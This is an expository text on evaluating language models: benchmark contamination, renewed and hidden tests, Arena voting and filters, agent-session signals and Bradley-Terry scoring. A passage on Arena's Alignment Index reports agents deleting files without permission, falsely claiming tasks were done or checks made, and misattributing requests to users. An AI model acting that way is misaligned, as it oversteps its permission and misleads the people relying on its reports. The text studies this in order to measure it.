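Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff can reveal signs of contamination without anyone having to write a twin test. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites comparisons of this kind that found such signs in code and mathematics. If a model's training data end in March, and it solves 60% of the contest problems from before March but only 35% of those from after, it may have memorised the earlier ones, but the contest may also have become harder. Comparing several models with different cutoffs helps, because a harder contest would lower all their scores at the same date, whereas contamination should make each model's score fall at its own cutoff. However, developers don't always publish the cutoff, and later fine-tuning may include newer text.

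Memorised text can also leave statistical traces. In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test based on the order of the questions. The order in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should give the published order about the same probability as a shuffled one. If the published order gets a clearly higher probability than almost all the shuffled ones, the file was very likely in the training data. A positive result is strong evidence, but the test needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it cannot detect paraphrases or questions scattered across the web.

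Another way to check for memorisation is to place a few questions from the same test before a new one. This normally makes the new question easier for a model to predict. If it becomes harder, the model may have been relying on memorised wording that the examples disturbed. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies this check to four small open models. On GSM8K, between 21% and 78% of the questions became harder to predict, depending on the model. None did on a version with the same wording and numbers but new meanings for the arithmetic operations. The paper concludes that memorised text is the only remaining explanation. That is too strong, because examples are especially useful when a problem has unfamiliar rules, and this alone would push the share of harder questions on the altered version towards zero.

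### When contamination adds little

Finding test questions in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They trained models from scratch, inserting questions from seven benchmarks between 4 and 144 times and holding out others for comparison. The effect was large at first. A model with 774 million parameters got 49% of the held-out questions right, 65% of those inserted 4 times, 81% of those inserted 12 times and 96% of those inserted 144 times. The researchers estimate that even a single copy could add up to 3 points, although 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

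These models had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study found most efficient. Developers now typically use far more. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at more than ten times that ratio. The effect shrinks with more clean text. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla ratio.

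This happens because the model forgets the questions as each later piece of text changes its parameters a little and gradually overwrites what it memorised. Bordt and colleagues also tested this on OLMo-7B, a much larger model, partway through its training. Adding four copies of the questions to the training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

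Further training may not completely erase the effect of test questions in the training data. In the original experiments, the effect of even 144 copies faded after enough further training. In a follow-up, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same relative amount of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect in the follow-up, while the intermediate numbers did not, probably because the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

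A model forgets test questions only through further training. Forgetting therefore protects against a test that was in the early web text, but not against one in the final round of fine-tuning, because the developer releases the model after that. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were in the set for reinforcement learning, one of the last stages of training.

The experiments also disagree about whether rewording the questions removes the advantage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions. Up to about ten copies made little difference, while around a hundred raised scores sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. But models this small could solve competition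 problems only from memory, so the experiment couldn't have shown a mixture of memory and ability.

In *LeakScale* (2026), by contrast, the effect of exposure persisted after changes to both the wording and the structure of the task. Its models had learned associations they could not have worked out on their own, and they answered four-option questions. One such association carries over much more easily than a page-long solution that must be reproduced word for word. Rewording an old test may therefore remove contamination for long written answers but not for multiple choice.

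Contamination can inflate scores without changing the ranking. If it adds five points to every model's score, the order stays the same. Tan and colleagues cite studies which found that contamination often has roughly this effect. The scores can then still help someone choose between two models, but they may mislead someone who wants to know whether either is good enough.

### Tests that keep changing

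The obvious remedy is to use questions written after the model was trained. LiveBench regularly adds new questions. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and records their dates, so users can select problems published after a model's training cutoff. Both use questions whose answers a program can check.

The main drawback of renewing a test is the labour it takes, which some newer tests reduce through automation. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes how SWE-bench, the test built from real bug reports, was made. SWE-bench's makers started with about 90,000 proposed code changes, set up the software for each project by hand, and ended with 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench-Live leaves the setup, the slowest part, to a language model, which reads a project's documentation, tries to install and run the software, and corrects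 its own commands until they work. SWE-rebench also collects and validates new tasks automatically. These systems can confirm that a known fix passes the checks, but not that the checks accept every correct fix. Checks that reject correct fixes were the most common flaw that OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified.

Renewing a test doesn't prevent saturation. LiveBench is renewed, yet it had one of the highest scores on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index. Renewal also gives little protection against soft contamination, because a new contest problem may need the same method as many old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier Codeforces problems.

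*Uncheatable Eval* dispenses with questions altogether. Tan and colleagues collect newly published news, fiction, code, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and measure how well a model predicts them. A text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits, so they express the result as a compression rate:

compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and the denominator is the text's original size in bits. In July 2026, the best of 80 models, Gemma-4-31B, had an average rate of 6.00%. At that rate, a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) article would take up 480 bits. Nobody has to write questions or an answer key, and the researchers can collect new text as often as they like.

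Compression rates on technical text had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on MMLU, so models that compressed text better also tended to score higher. However, the 80 models range from half a billion to about 36 billion parameters, and larger models are better at almost everything, so the correlation would be weaker among models of similar size. The method also works only for base models, before developers fine-tune them into assistants, so it can't show whether a model follows instructions. New text may also contain older material, since a news article may quote an old press release and a paper may have been online elsewhere for months.

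### Tests that are hard to copy

A hidden test can keep the same questions for years, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. They can't check the scores themselves or look for wrong answers in the key, as researchers did with MMLU. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that this makes independent verification harder and could hold back research. Organisers also can't keep the questions completely secret if they test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because they have to send it the questions. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, assuming that developers don't usually train on such data. They held a few problems back from everyone so that they could later check whether the rest had leaked.

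Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a test that anyone could use to evaluate a model but not to train one. When a language model reads a question, it computes and stores a set of numbers for each token at each of its layers. It needs only these numbers to start answering, whereas standard training needs the text. The organisers would therefore publish the stored numbers instead of the question, with the answer in plain text. For this to work, recovering the question must be impractical, the model must answer about as well as it would from the text, and the numbers must be convertible for use with other models. Conversion is difficult because every model has its own internal format, and any errors would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

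A more basic problem is that the design includes the numbers from the first layer, which in a standard model depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the model that produced them could compute these numbers for every token in its vocabulary and match them to recover the question. The proposal would have to leave out or disguise that layer to keep the text secret, but the model can't continue an answer normally without it.

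### Questions written to defeat models

Test organisers can also ask people to find what current models get wrong. Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in September 2020, made this a continuous process. People wrote questions to fool a particular model, and others checked that a person could answer them. Researchers then used the questions to test and train the next model, which a new round of writers tried to fool. Unlike BIG-bench's volunteers, these writers saw immediately whether a question had fooled the model.

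Humanity's Last Exam applied the idea to expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, submitted questions from their own fields, so the test could cover subjects that no small team would know. To remove questions that were already too easy, the organisers first tried each one on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly.

But the filter also raises the share of bad questions. Suppose contributors send in 100 questions, of which 5 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, but it keeps nearly all of the 5 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers then have to find these errors in specialised subjects, where few people could spot them.

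Selecting questions that certain models get wrong also distorts the scores. Those models start near zero by design, while a model from another company, with different weaknesses, may score higher without being better. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how often the model fails on ordinary questions in the same subject.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses this kind of selection and also keeps its test sentences private, publishing only a leaderboard and some examples. For each of 30 languages, professional linguists wrote sentences that depend on grammar English lacks, such as vowel harmony in Finnish. Models have to decide whether each sentence is correct, and the linguists kept the sentences that were hardest for current models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36. The same models can often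 translate competently into these languages, so the test reveals a real weakness, but the selection makes that weakness look more common than it is in everyday text.

### Comparing old and new editions

Changing a test's questions makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Suppose model A got 70% on the January edition of a test and model B got 74% on the June edition. If A then gets 78% on the June questions, the June edition was easier and A is probably ahead, even though B's score was higher than A's first one. Without running A on the June questions, nobody can tell whether B scored higher because it is a better model or because its questions were easier. Al-Lawati and colleagues count this loss of a consistent baseline among the main drawbacks of renewed tests.

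Rerunning old models is the simplest way to link two editions, but it costs money, and only open-weight models are sure to remain available. Alternatively, each new edition can keep some old questions, as school exams do, to estimate how much the difficulty has changed. This estimate is rough, because with 100 shared questions, the score of a single model at 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The shared questions are also the oldest, so newer models are more likely to have trained on them. A newer model would then do too well on the shared questions, making the new ones seem harder than they are. Keeping the shared questions hidden reduces this problem unless they leak.

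### How long a new test lasts

In documented cases, well-known tests have stayed useful for only a short time. GSM8K appeared in 2021, and according to Zhang and colleagues, top models had passed 95% by June 2024. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. The best score on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, rose to about 80% in eight months. Jiang and colleagues report that level for systems built on Claude Fable 5. Broken tasks and copied solutions may explain part of the rise, but either way the test was no longer useful for comparing leading models.

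These tests are not a representative sample, because they are well known partly for how visibly they became saturated. In Akhtar and colleagues' survey, more than half of the tests less than two years old were not yet saturated, including Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025.

Contamination shortens a public test's useful life even further, because its questions are certain to be new only to models whose training ended before they were published. A test published in March may already be in the training data of a model released that autumn. Annual editions would therefore be too infrequent for a field like coding, where SWE-Bench Pro went from difficult for models to nearly solved in less than a year.

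## How public judgements are collected

People constantly bring new prompts to a public voting platform, so its organisers do not need to release new editions. But because the organisers choose neither the questions nor the judges, they need rules and filters to keep the votes comparable.

### One battle from start to finish

Visitors to Arena first accept terms of use that allow the data to be published, then see an empty text box. Chiang and colleagues deliberately provided no sample prompts. They reasoned that people would take part to get free answers to their own questions, and that those questions would be varied and close to real use.

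Because visitors write their own prompts, some prompts can't test the models. In August 2025, an image model nicknamed "nano-banana" drew many new visitors to Arena, and some of them asked for pictures in battles between models that could only produce text. That September, Arena began filtering these requests out of its vision leaderboard and then its text leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

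Arena picks two models at random, and both answer a user's request. Because users don't choose the models, fans of one model can't enter it only for questions it handles well. Random selection also keeps any model from getting harder questions than the others on average. Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted for an answer, so that a company's reputation doesn't influence the vote.

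If neither response is clearly better, the user can ask for changes, and both models continue the conversation. Few people did this up to January 2024. Conversations in that period averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about two-thirds ended after a single exchange. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle long conversations.

The tenant then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". Without the last two options, people who saw no difference would have to pick a winner arbitrarily. "Both are bad" also distinguishes two useless letters from two equally good ones.

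### Removing bad votes

A model's answers can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden, for example if a voter asks who made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore searched the conversations for the names of models and companies, such as Claude and OpenAI, and excluded any that contained them. A simple keyword search would also exclude harmless conversations that mention a person called Claude, and it can't detect when a voter recognises a model by its style. A separate moderation system flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe.

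Arena has since added more filters. One removes battles in which both answers come from the same model, which occasionally happens when the site reaches a model through two connections. Another removes duplicate votes, and Arena extended it to image and video generation in January 2026. At the same time, Arena began applying its checks for leaked identities and poor-quality data more consistently to all votes. The rankings changed very little, so the bad votes that these checks had previously missed can't have distorted the order much, though this doesn't show what effect any remaining bad votes have.

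Careless or biased voters are harder to find, because no single vote is wrong. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. In the simplest version, a vote counts as 1 if the person preferred the second model and 0 if they preferred the first. Each new vote gets the value

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier votes on that pair and k is the number of those at least as high as the new vote. If 19 of 99 earlier voters preferred the second model, another vote for it gets p = 20/100 = 0.2. One such vote is unremarkable, but a long run of them suggests that the person is not judging as others do. To detect a run, the researchers combine a person's values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all the votes and checks whether the total is larger than chance would explain.

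If each vote has p = 0.2, reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least nine votes in a row, and more after a correction for repeated testing. By January 2024, the average user had cast fewer than three votes. The test can therefore detect only heavy users, though they also have the most influence. It also can't distinguish a manipulator from someone with unusual taste, which is a problem because no vote on the platform is incorrect. Arena began to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns in September 2025, more than two years after its launch.

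Random votes shrink the gaps between models but don't systematically favour any of them. If a model wins 64% of the careful votes against a rival and one vote in ten is random, its share falls only slightly, to 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50% = 62.6%. Votes that always go to the same model can change the models' ranking.

### How Arena pairs the models

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, all publicly available models usually have the same chance of being selected for a battle. Arena can adjust the chances to protect the leaderboard's integrity or improve the experience for users. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of extra battles for new and leading models. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two of them, so up to 80% may include an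 unreleased model that its developer is testing.

Chiang and colleagues had proposed a much less even draw, which sends people to the pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. The chance of drawing a pair is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where v is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of votes it already has. If the variance is equal, a pair with 100 votes is about a thousand times as likely to come up as one with 10,000. This gives a stable ranking from fewer votes, but visitors would keep seeing the same few matchups.

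When Arena calculates the scores, it corrects for some pairs of models being more likely to be drawn than others. If one pair is twice as likely to be drawn as another, each of its votes counts half as much.

A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. If a model wins half of 1,000 decisive votes, its win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to show roughly where the model ranks, but not to distinguish it from models with similar scores. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test without pausing and publishes the score, so a developer can't withdraw the model if the early votes look bad.

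Since July 2026, developers have been able to see a score without waiting for public votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes AutoEvals, which rank models with the help of reward models trained on past votes to predict which answer people would choose. An early AutoEval score is a prediction of the vote, so it can be wrong about a new model whose answers differ from any that earlier voters saw.

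### Votes from ordinary chats

Many visitors to Arena choose a model, chat with it directly and never enter a battle. For three years these conversations did not affect the rankings. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles. Two randomly drawn models answer mid-conversation, and the visitor can choose the better answer or skip the vote.

On 12 May the company started counting these votes, and it planned to add those cast from March to May gradually over the following month. The main benefit was getting more votes a day, which settles a new model's rank sooner.

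Prompts from converted chats include the earlier conversation and tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. For example, a user may ask the two models to help finish a spreadsheet after half an hour of work on it, rather than start a battle out of curiosity with a riddle. These chats are probably closer to real work, and they make the data less dependent on single exchanges than it was early on.

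A model that is good at coding can now score higher without having improved, just as benchmark scores can change when the questions do. Arena's announcement gives the direction of the shift but not its size. A change in score between February and June 2026 is therefore hard to interpret, especially if it is only a few points.

A voter who finds two answers equally good can declare a tie in an ordinary battle, but will probably skip the vote in one converted from a chat. Arena doesn't use skips, so every vote it counts from a converted chat has a winner. Arena also found that voters in converted chats favour the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. It corrects for both biases when it calculates the scores.

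### Who judges on other platforms

Anyone who visits Arena can take part. The French government's Compar:IA, which the culture ministry and the state's digital directorate run, also lets anyone compare two unnamed models, but most of its users write in French. After the vote, it shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each one used.

Researchers can also recruit and pay the judges. In PRISM, a project led from the University of Oxford, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to language models. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 instead of only choosing the best. The other platforms in the table serve specialists.

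| Platform | Who judges | What they judge | What it records | Size and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA | Members of the public, mostly French speakers | Answers to their own prompts | A preference, with optional comments on individual answers | Opened in October 2024; about 250,000 votes by February 2026 |
| PRISM | A paid panel | Conversations, including some about values and controversial subjects | A score for each answer and a profile of each participant | Published in 2024; about 8,000 conversations with 21 models |
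| SciArena | Researchers | Long answers based on the scientific literature | A vote | Opened in July 2025; about 13,000 votes from 102 researchers at launch |
| Copilot Arena | Programmers at work | Two code completions in their own editor | The completion they accept | Launched in 2024; more than 11,000 votes on 10 models by early 2025 |
| DSArena | People with data to analyse | Two complete data-analysis reports | A winner, optional reasons, and measurements of the work and report | Published in 2026; 2,038 votes from 779 people on 12 models over four months |

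Of these arrangements, only a paid panel lets the organisers choose the judges. They can recruit a balanced group, and they know which participants preferred which answers. But paid participants talk to a model because they were asked to, so they have less at stake than someone who needs its help, such as a tenant who needs a letter. Scores out of 100 can show how much better one answer is than another, but two people who think equally well of an answer may score it 70 and 85.

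Expert judges are more likely to notice a false claim, but there are far fewer of them, so each has more influence on the ranking. When SciArena opened, its 102 researchers had cast about 130 votes each on average, so the ranking reflected the habits of a small group.

Copilot Arena collects judgements during programmers' ordinary work, with no separate rating step. The programmer sees two suggestions, one above the other, and accepts one with a keystroke. Having to fix the code after a bad choice gives the programmer a reason to choose carefully, but a programmer in the middle of a task may also accept whatever looks right at a glance.

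*DSArena* collects more information with each vote. The user uploads data, describes the task and selects one model, and the platform adds a second. It then shows the two models' reports in random order, without naming the models. This blinding is weaker than Arena's, because the user knows that one report comes from the model they chose and may guess which. Users must pick a winner, and can then tick reasons such as "More accurate" or "Better charts". The platform also logs nine features of each analysis, including how long it took and how many figures the report contains.

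The 12 models appeared in an average of about 340 comparisons each, roughly a third of the votes Arena requires before listing a model. A specialist platform can't easily collect that many votes, because reading two complete reports takes much longer than comparing two short letters.

### From votes to behaviour

Comparing models becomes even harder when they work as agents, planning a task and carrying it out with tools such as web search and a command line. When Arena (2026) launched Agent Arena on 4 June, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool uses, and some had far more. Few people would supervise two agents through the same job and check both results.

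Agent Arena therefore gives each person one agent and measures how the work goes. In a single week, people set it 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. The first ranking had five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's final click on a task was approval or disapproval
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaints
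- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- **Bash recovery:** how many more commands the agent needed to get one to work after making a mistake in Bash, a common command language
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

The user's reactions determine the first three signals. The last two come from the computer's responses, so they can reveal errors that the user never sees.

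Arena randomly assigns each session an orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to use. If users chose the orchestrator, people with the hardest problems might pick the strongest model, which would then seem to fail more often. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of people and tasks on average. Arena doesn't reveal the orchestrator even after the user gives feedback, according to its guide to Agent Mode (Arena, 2026).

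A model's effect on a signal is the weighted average outcome of its own sessions minus the weighted average for all sessions:

effect of model m = (Σₘ w·y / Σₘ w) − (Σ w·y / Σ w)

Here y is a session's outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and w is the session's weight. Σₘ sums over the sessions with model m, and Σ sums over all sessions. The weights cancel out differences in how often Arena assigns each model and give recent sessions more influence.

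Suppose three models succeed in 70% of 600 sessions, 60% of 300 and 50% of 100. The success rate across all 1,000 sessions is 65%, so without weights the strongest model would seem only 5 points better than average. Because it has the most sessions, it raises the average that Arena compares it with. With weights that make the three models count equally, the average is 60% and the strongest model's effect is 10 points.

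Arena calculated the effects separately for each signal and averaged them into a figure called net improvement. On 13 August, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, at its high setting, a net improvement of 12.19% in a ranking based on 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models. Because these figures are relative to the average, adding a strong model can lower the other models' scores even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

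Random assignment doesn't remove every bias. Arena sometimes switches to a different model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable, so some sessions involve more than one model. More importantly, random assignment makes sessions comparable when they begin, but the sessions in which users later click a button may not be. If one model's users click only when annoyed, while another's also click when pleased, the first model will look worse than it is.

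### Why Arena redefined two signals

Two of the original signals had this problem more obviously, because they counted only what happened after a mistake. Suppose one model makes 50 mistakes and fixes 40 of them when the user points them out, while another makes 5 and fixes 3. The original steerability signal would score the first model higher, at 80% against 60%, although it made ten times as many mistakes and left 10 unfixed, compared with the second model's 2.

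On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the signal to include every agent turn it can judge. A model now gets credit for work that needs no correction, and repeated corrections count against it more than a single one it resolves at once. Arena explained that the newest leading models need correcting less often, which the old score had not captured.

Arena's Bash recovery signal had the same flaw, since it gave no credit to a model that made no command-line errors. It also counted the next successful command after an error as a recovery, even if that command was unrelated to the error. On 12 October Arena replaced the signal with Bash reliability, which measures failures per command.

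Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its fixed rules had sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search result as an error, and had missed real errors in chains of commands. An LLM judge now considers the purpose and outcome of each command and the cause of any error. This change shifted many models' scores. The new definition is more sensible, but the score now depends partly on the judge's accuracy, and Arena can change a ranking of this type by redefining a signal, even if the models behave the same.

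### The Alignment Index and the November update

Users can be satisfied with an agent that has misled them. On 8 October Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking that tracks three such failures in agent sessions: unauthorised actions, false claims that a task is finished, and false attribution, such as wrongly claiming that the user asked for a chapter to be cut.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena (2026) reported that newer generations did better, but that even leading models had deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models.

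These failures also show the limits of the main ranking's signals. If an agent falsely claims to have checked a spreadsheet, the user may well thank it and click to approve the work, and both reactions would raise the agent's score.

Arena updated its methodology again on 18 November and made the Agent Arena Index its main ranking. The index gives equal weight to task completion (previously called confirmed success), praise versus complaint, steerability and Bash reliability. Tool hallucination no longer counts towards the ranking. By 22 November Arena was also showing scores in points instead of percentages, with separate indices for knowledge work, coding and chat.

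That day's ranking in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, however, it scored slightly lower (1,338) than Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,346) and about the same as Opus 5.5 (1,334). All three were at maximum settings. Fable 5.2's large overall lead must therefore come from the other three signals. The median task took about an hour and cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 with Opus 5.5. Someone who mainly wants a finished job might reasonably choose one of the cheaper models.

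### An agent platform that kept the vote

Arena still uses votes for its chat leaderboards, and since October 2026 people can also vote between two images within an agent session. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people vote on entire agent tasks. Two unnamed agents attempt the same task on matching cloud computers, and a person judges which did better. Neither agent gets an easier task, whereas Agent Arena has to average out differences in task difficulty over a very large number of sessions.

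Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Many of the tasks involved several applications, ambiguous instructions or open-ended requests. They report "striking ranking reversals" compared with static benchmarks. But with about 367 battles per agent, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so chance could explain a reversal between two closely matched agents.

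Despite the reversals, correctness was the main influence on voters' choices. When two agents completed about as much of a task, voters preferred the one that interacted better with them and corrected its own mistakes. The researchers also found errors that they say static benchmarks fail to evaluate, such as losing track of earlier steps in a long task. At least part of the disagreement may therefore come from the tasks, since a fixed test with longer and vaguer tasks might have ranked the agents more as the voters did.

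## How votes become a ranking

Each vote compares two models, but a leaderboard has to rank hundreds. The 366 models on Arena's text leaderboard of 10 June 2026 form 66,795 pairs, so its 6.8 million votes average only about 100 per pair. Many pairs have no votes because Arena retired one model before the other existed. The ranking therefore has to compare models that faced different opponents.

### Why the share of wins misleads

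Suppose people cast 1,200 votes on four models, with no ties:

- A beats B by 200 votes to 100
- B beats C by 200 to 100
- A beats C by 240 to 60
- D beats C by 180 to 120 and meets no other model

Model A wins 73% of its votes, D 60%, B 50% and C 31%. Ranking the models by win rate would put D above B, even though B wins 67% of its votes against C, the only opponent they share, and D wins 60%. D's overall rate is higher because all of its votes are against C, the weakest of the four, while half of B's are against A, the strongest.

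A platform could keep differences in opponent strength from skewing models' win rates by giving every model the same opponents equally often, but this is hard when models keep joining and leaving. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which has people vote on browser games built by coding agents, reports both the raw win rate and a score adjusted for opponent strength.

### One strength per model

The usual way to make this adjustment is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

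Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. B won two votes for every one it lost to C, so its strength is 2. A beat B by the same ratio, so its strength is 4. This also fits A's 240 wins in 300 votes against C, since 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. D won three votes for every two it lost to C, so its strength is 1.5.

Arena converts strengths to a scale like the one used in chess. A model's Arena score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. In terms of scores, the formula is:

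P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76% and 400 points means 91%. The constant doesn't affect these chances. Chatbot Arena chose it so that an older open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored exactly 1,114. If C gets 1,000 points, the example looks like this:

| Model | Raw win rate | Strength | Score | Expected win rate against the other three |
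|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 4 | 1,241 | 73% |
| B | 50% | 2 | 1,120 | 52% |
| D | 60% | 1.5 | 1,070 | 43% |
| C | 31% | 1 | 1,000 | 31% |

The last column averages a model's predicted chances of beating each of the others, which is how *3D GameDev Arena* presents its adjusted score. D now ranks below B. B's predicted share of votes against D is 57%, although voters have not compared the two directly.

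In this example, the strengths fit every result exactly. Real votes never fit so well, so Arena uses maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Any set of strengths implies a probability for each vote, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. For instance, D's 180–120 result against C is about 8,000 times as probable if D's strength is 1.5 than if it is 2.5. A computer adjusts all the strengths together until no change makes the record more probable. Each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number, which for A is 300 × 2/3 + 300 × 4/5 = 440.

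Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each vote is a row of data with one column per model. The row has 1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second's and 0 in the rest, and the outcome is whether the first model won. The coefficients are the logarithms of the models' strengths. Arena can add columns for other influences on votes, such as an answer's length or position on the screen, to correct for them. Developers also use the Bradley-Terry formula to train reward models.

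### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

Chatbot Arena first ranked models with the Elo system, which chess federations use. Elo has the same formula for the chance of winning, but it updates the two scores after every game instead of fitting all the results at once:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one battle can move a score. Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, K is 32 and each wins one of two battles. After the first, the winner has 1,016 points and the loser 984. The loser then wins the second battle and gains 17.5 points, because its win was less expected. It finishes ahead, 1,001.5 to 998.5. If the order of the battles were reversed, the other model would finish ahead.

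Chiang and colleagues switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. They reasoned that giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but most language models stay the same after release. The platform also has the full history of votes, so it doesn't need to update scores one game at a time. The Elo scores had also varied considerably. Recalculating them with the votes in 1,000 random orders had made them steadier, but the margins of error from this method were too wide. The switch hardly changed the ranking.

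Bradley-Terry requires each entry to be the same model throughout, so the team also separated versions it had previously combined. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, so the March version would win about 57% of votes between them. The gap could also have come from a change in the visitors or the opponents, so the team brought the March version back to check. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. Developers can also change a commercial model without notice, in which case the platform would average two different models under one name.

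### What a tie counts for

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, although about a third of battles end in one. Arena counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. If 150 more people compared A and B and all declared a tie, A's record would go from 200–100 to 275–175, and its lead, calculated from those votes alone, would shrink from 120 points to 79. A 100-point lead therefore means a 64% win rate with ties counted as half a win. If a third of the votes are ties, the stronger model wins about 71% of the rest.

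This method assumes that a tie is evidence that two models are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties mostly aren't evidence of this. They went through three sets of votes in order, predicting each vote from the current scores before updating them. Skipping the updates for ties usually improved the predictions, by about 1% on average for Bradley-Terry. In a sample of 3,000 battles, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions. For example, two models may tie because both correctly name the capital of Australia, even if one model is much stronger. The gap between the models' scores had little effect on the chance of a tie.

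But the gain in accuracy was small, and the test used a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every vote, whereas Arena fits all the votes together. If ties are about as common between closely matched models as between unevenly matched ones, counting each tie as half a win for both models shrinks all the gaps between scores but has little effect on the ranking.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats ties and "both are bad" verdicts as separate outcomes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1 and sets the chance of a "both are bad" verdict at 1/(1 + strength A + strength B). Two models with a strength of 1 would get this verdict a third of the time, and two with a strength of 4 would get it a ninth of the time. These scores therefore contain some information about absolute quality, unlike ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, which depend only on how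 often each model beats the others.

### Votes with different weights

Arena gives less weight to votes on frequently drawn pairs. This weighting would not change the scores in the four-model example, because the strengths there fit every result. When no set of strengths fits every result, the scores are a compromise between the results, and without weighting, the pairs with the most votes would have the most influence on the scores.

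Arena states in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever chance each model has of being drawn. But reweighting can't supply votes for pairs that never met, such as A and D. It also makes the scores less precise, because a few unusual votes on a rare pair have more influence. When Arena improved its weighting in July 2025, it warned in its changelog of wider margins of error and more ties in the ranking, especially where models had few votes.

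In December 2025, LMArena published the code for these calculations. Anyone can rerun them, though only on the fraction of votes that the company has released.

### Margins of error and rank spreads

Arena shows a 95% margin of error beside each score. It used to calculate these margins by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes, recalculating the scores for each sample and measuring how much the scores vary. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives almost the same margins with much less computation.

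For evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of Arena score, so a model with n votes has a margin of roughly 680/√n points. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many votes. The formula gives 13 points for 2,906 votes and 4 points for 27,189, and Arena published margins of 11 and 5 for two models with those vote counts.

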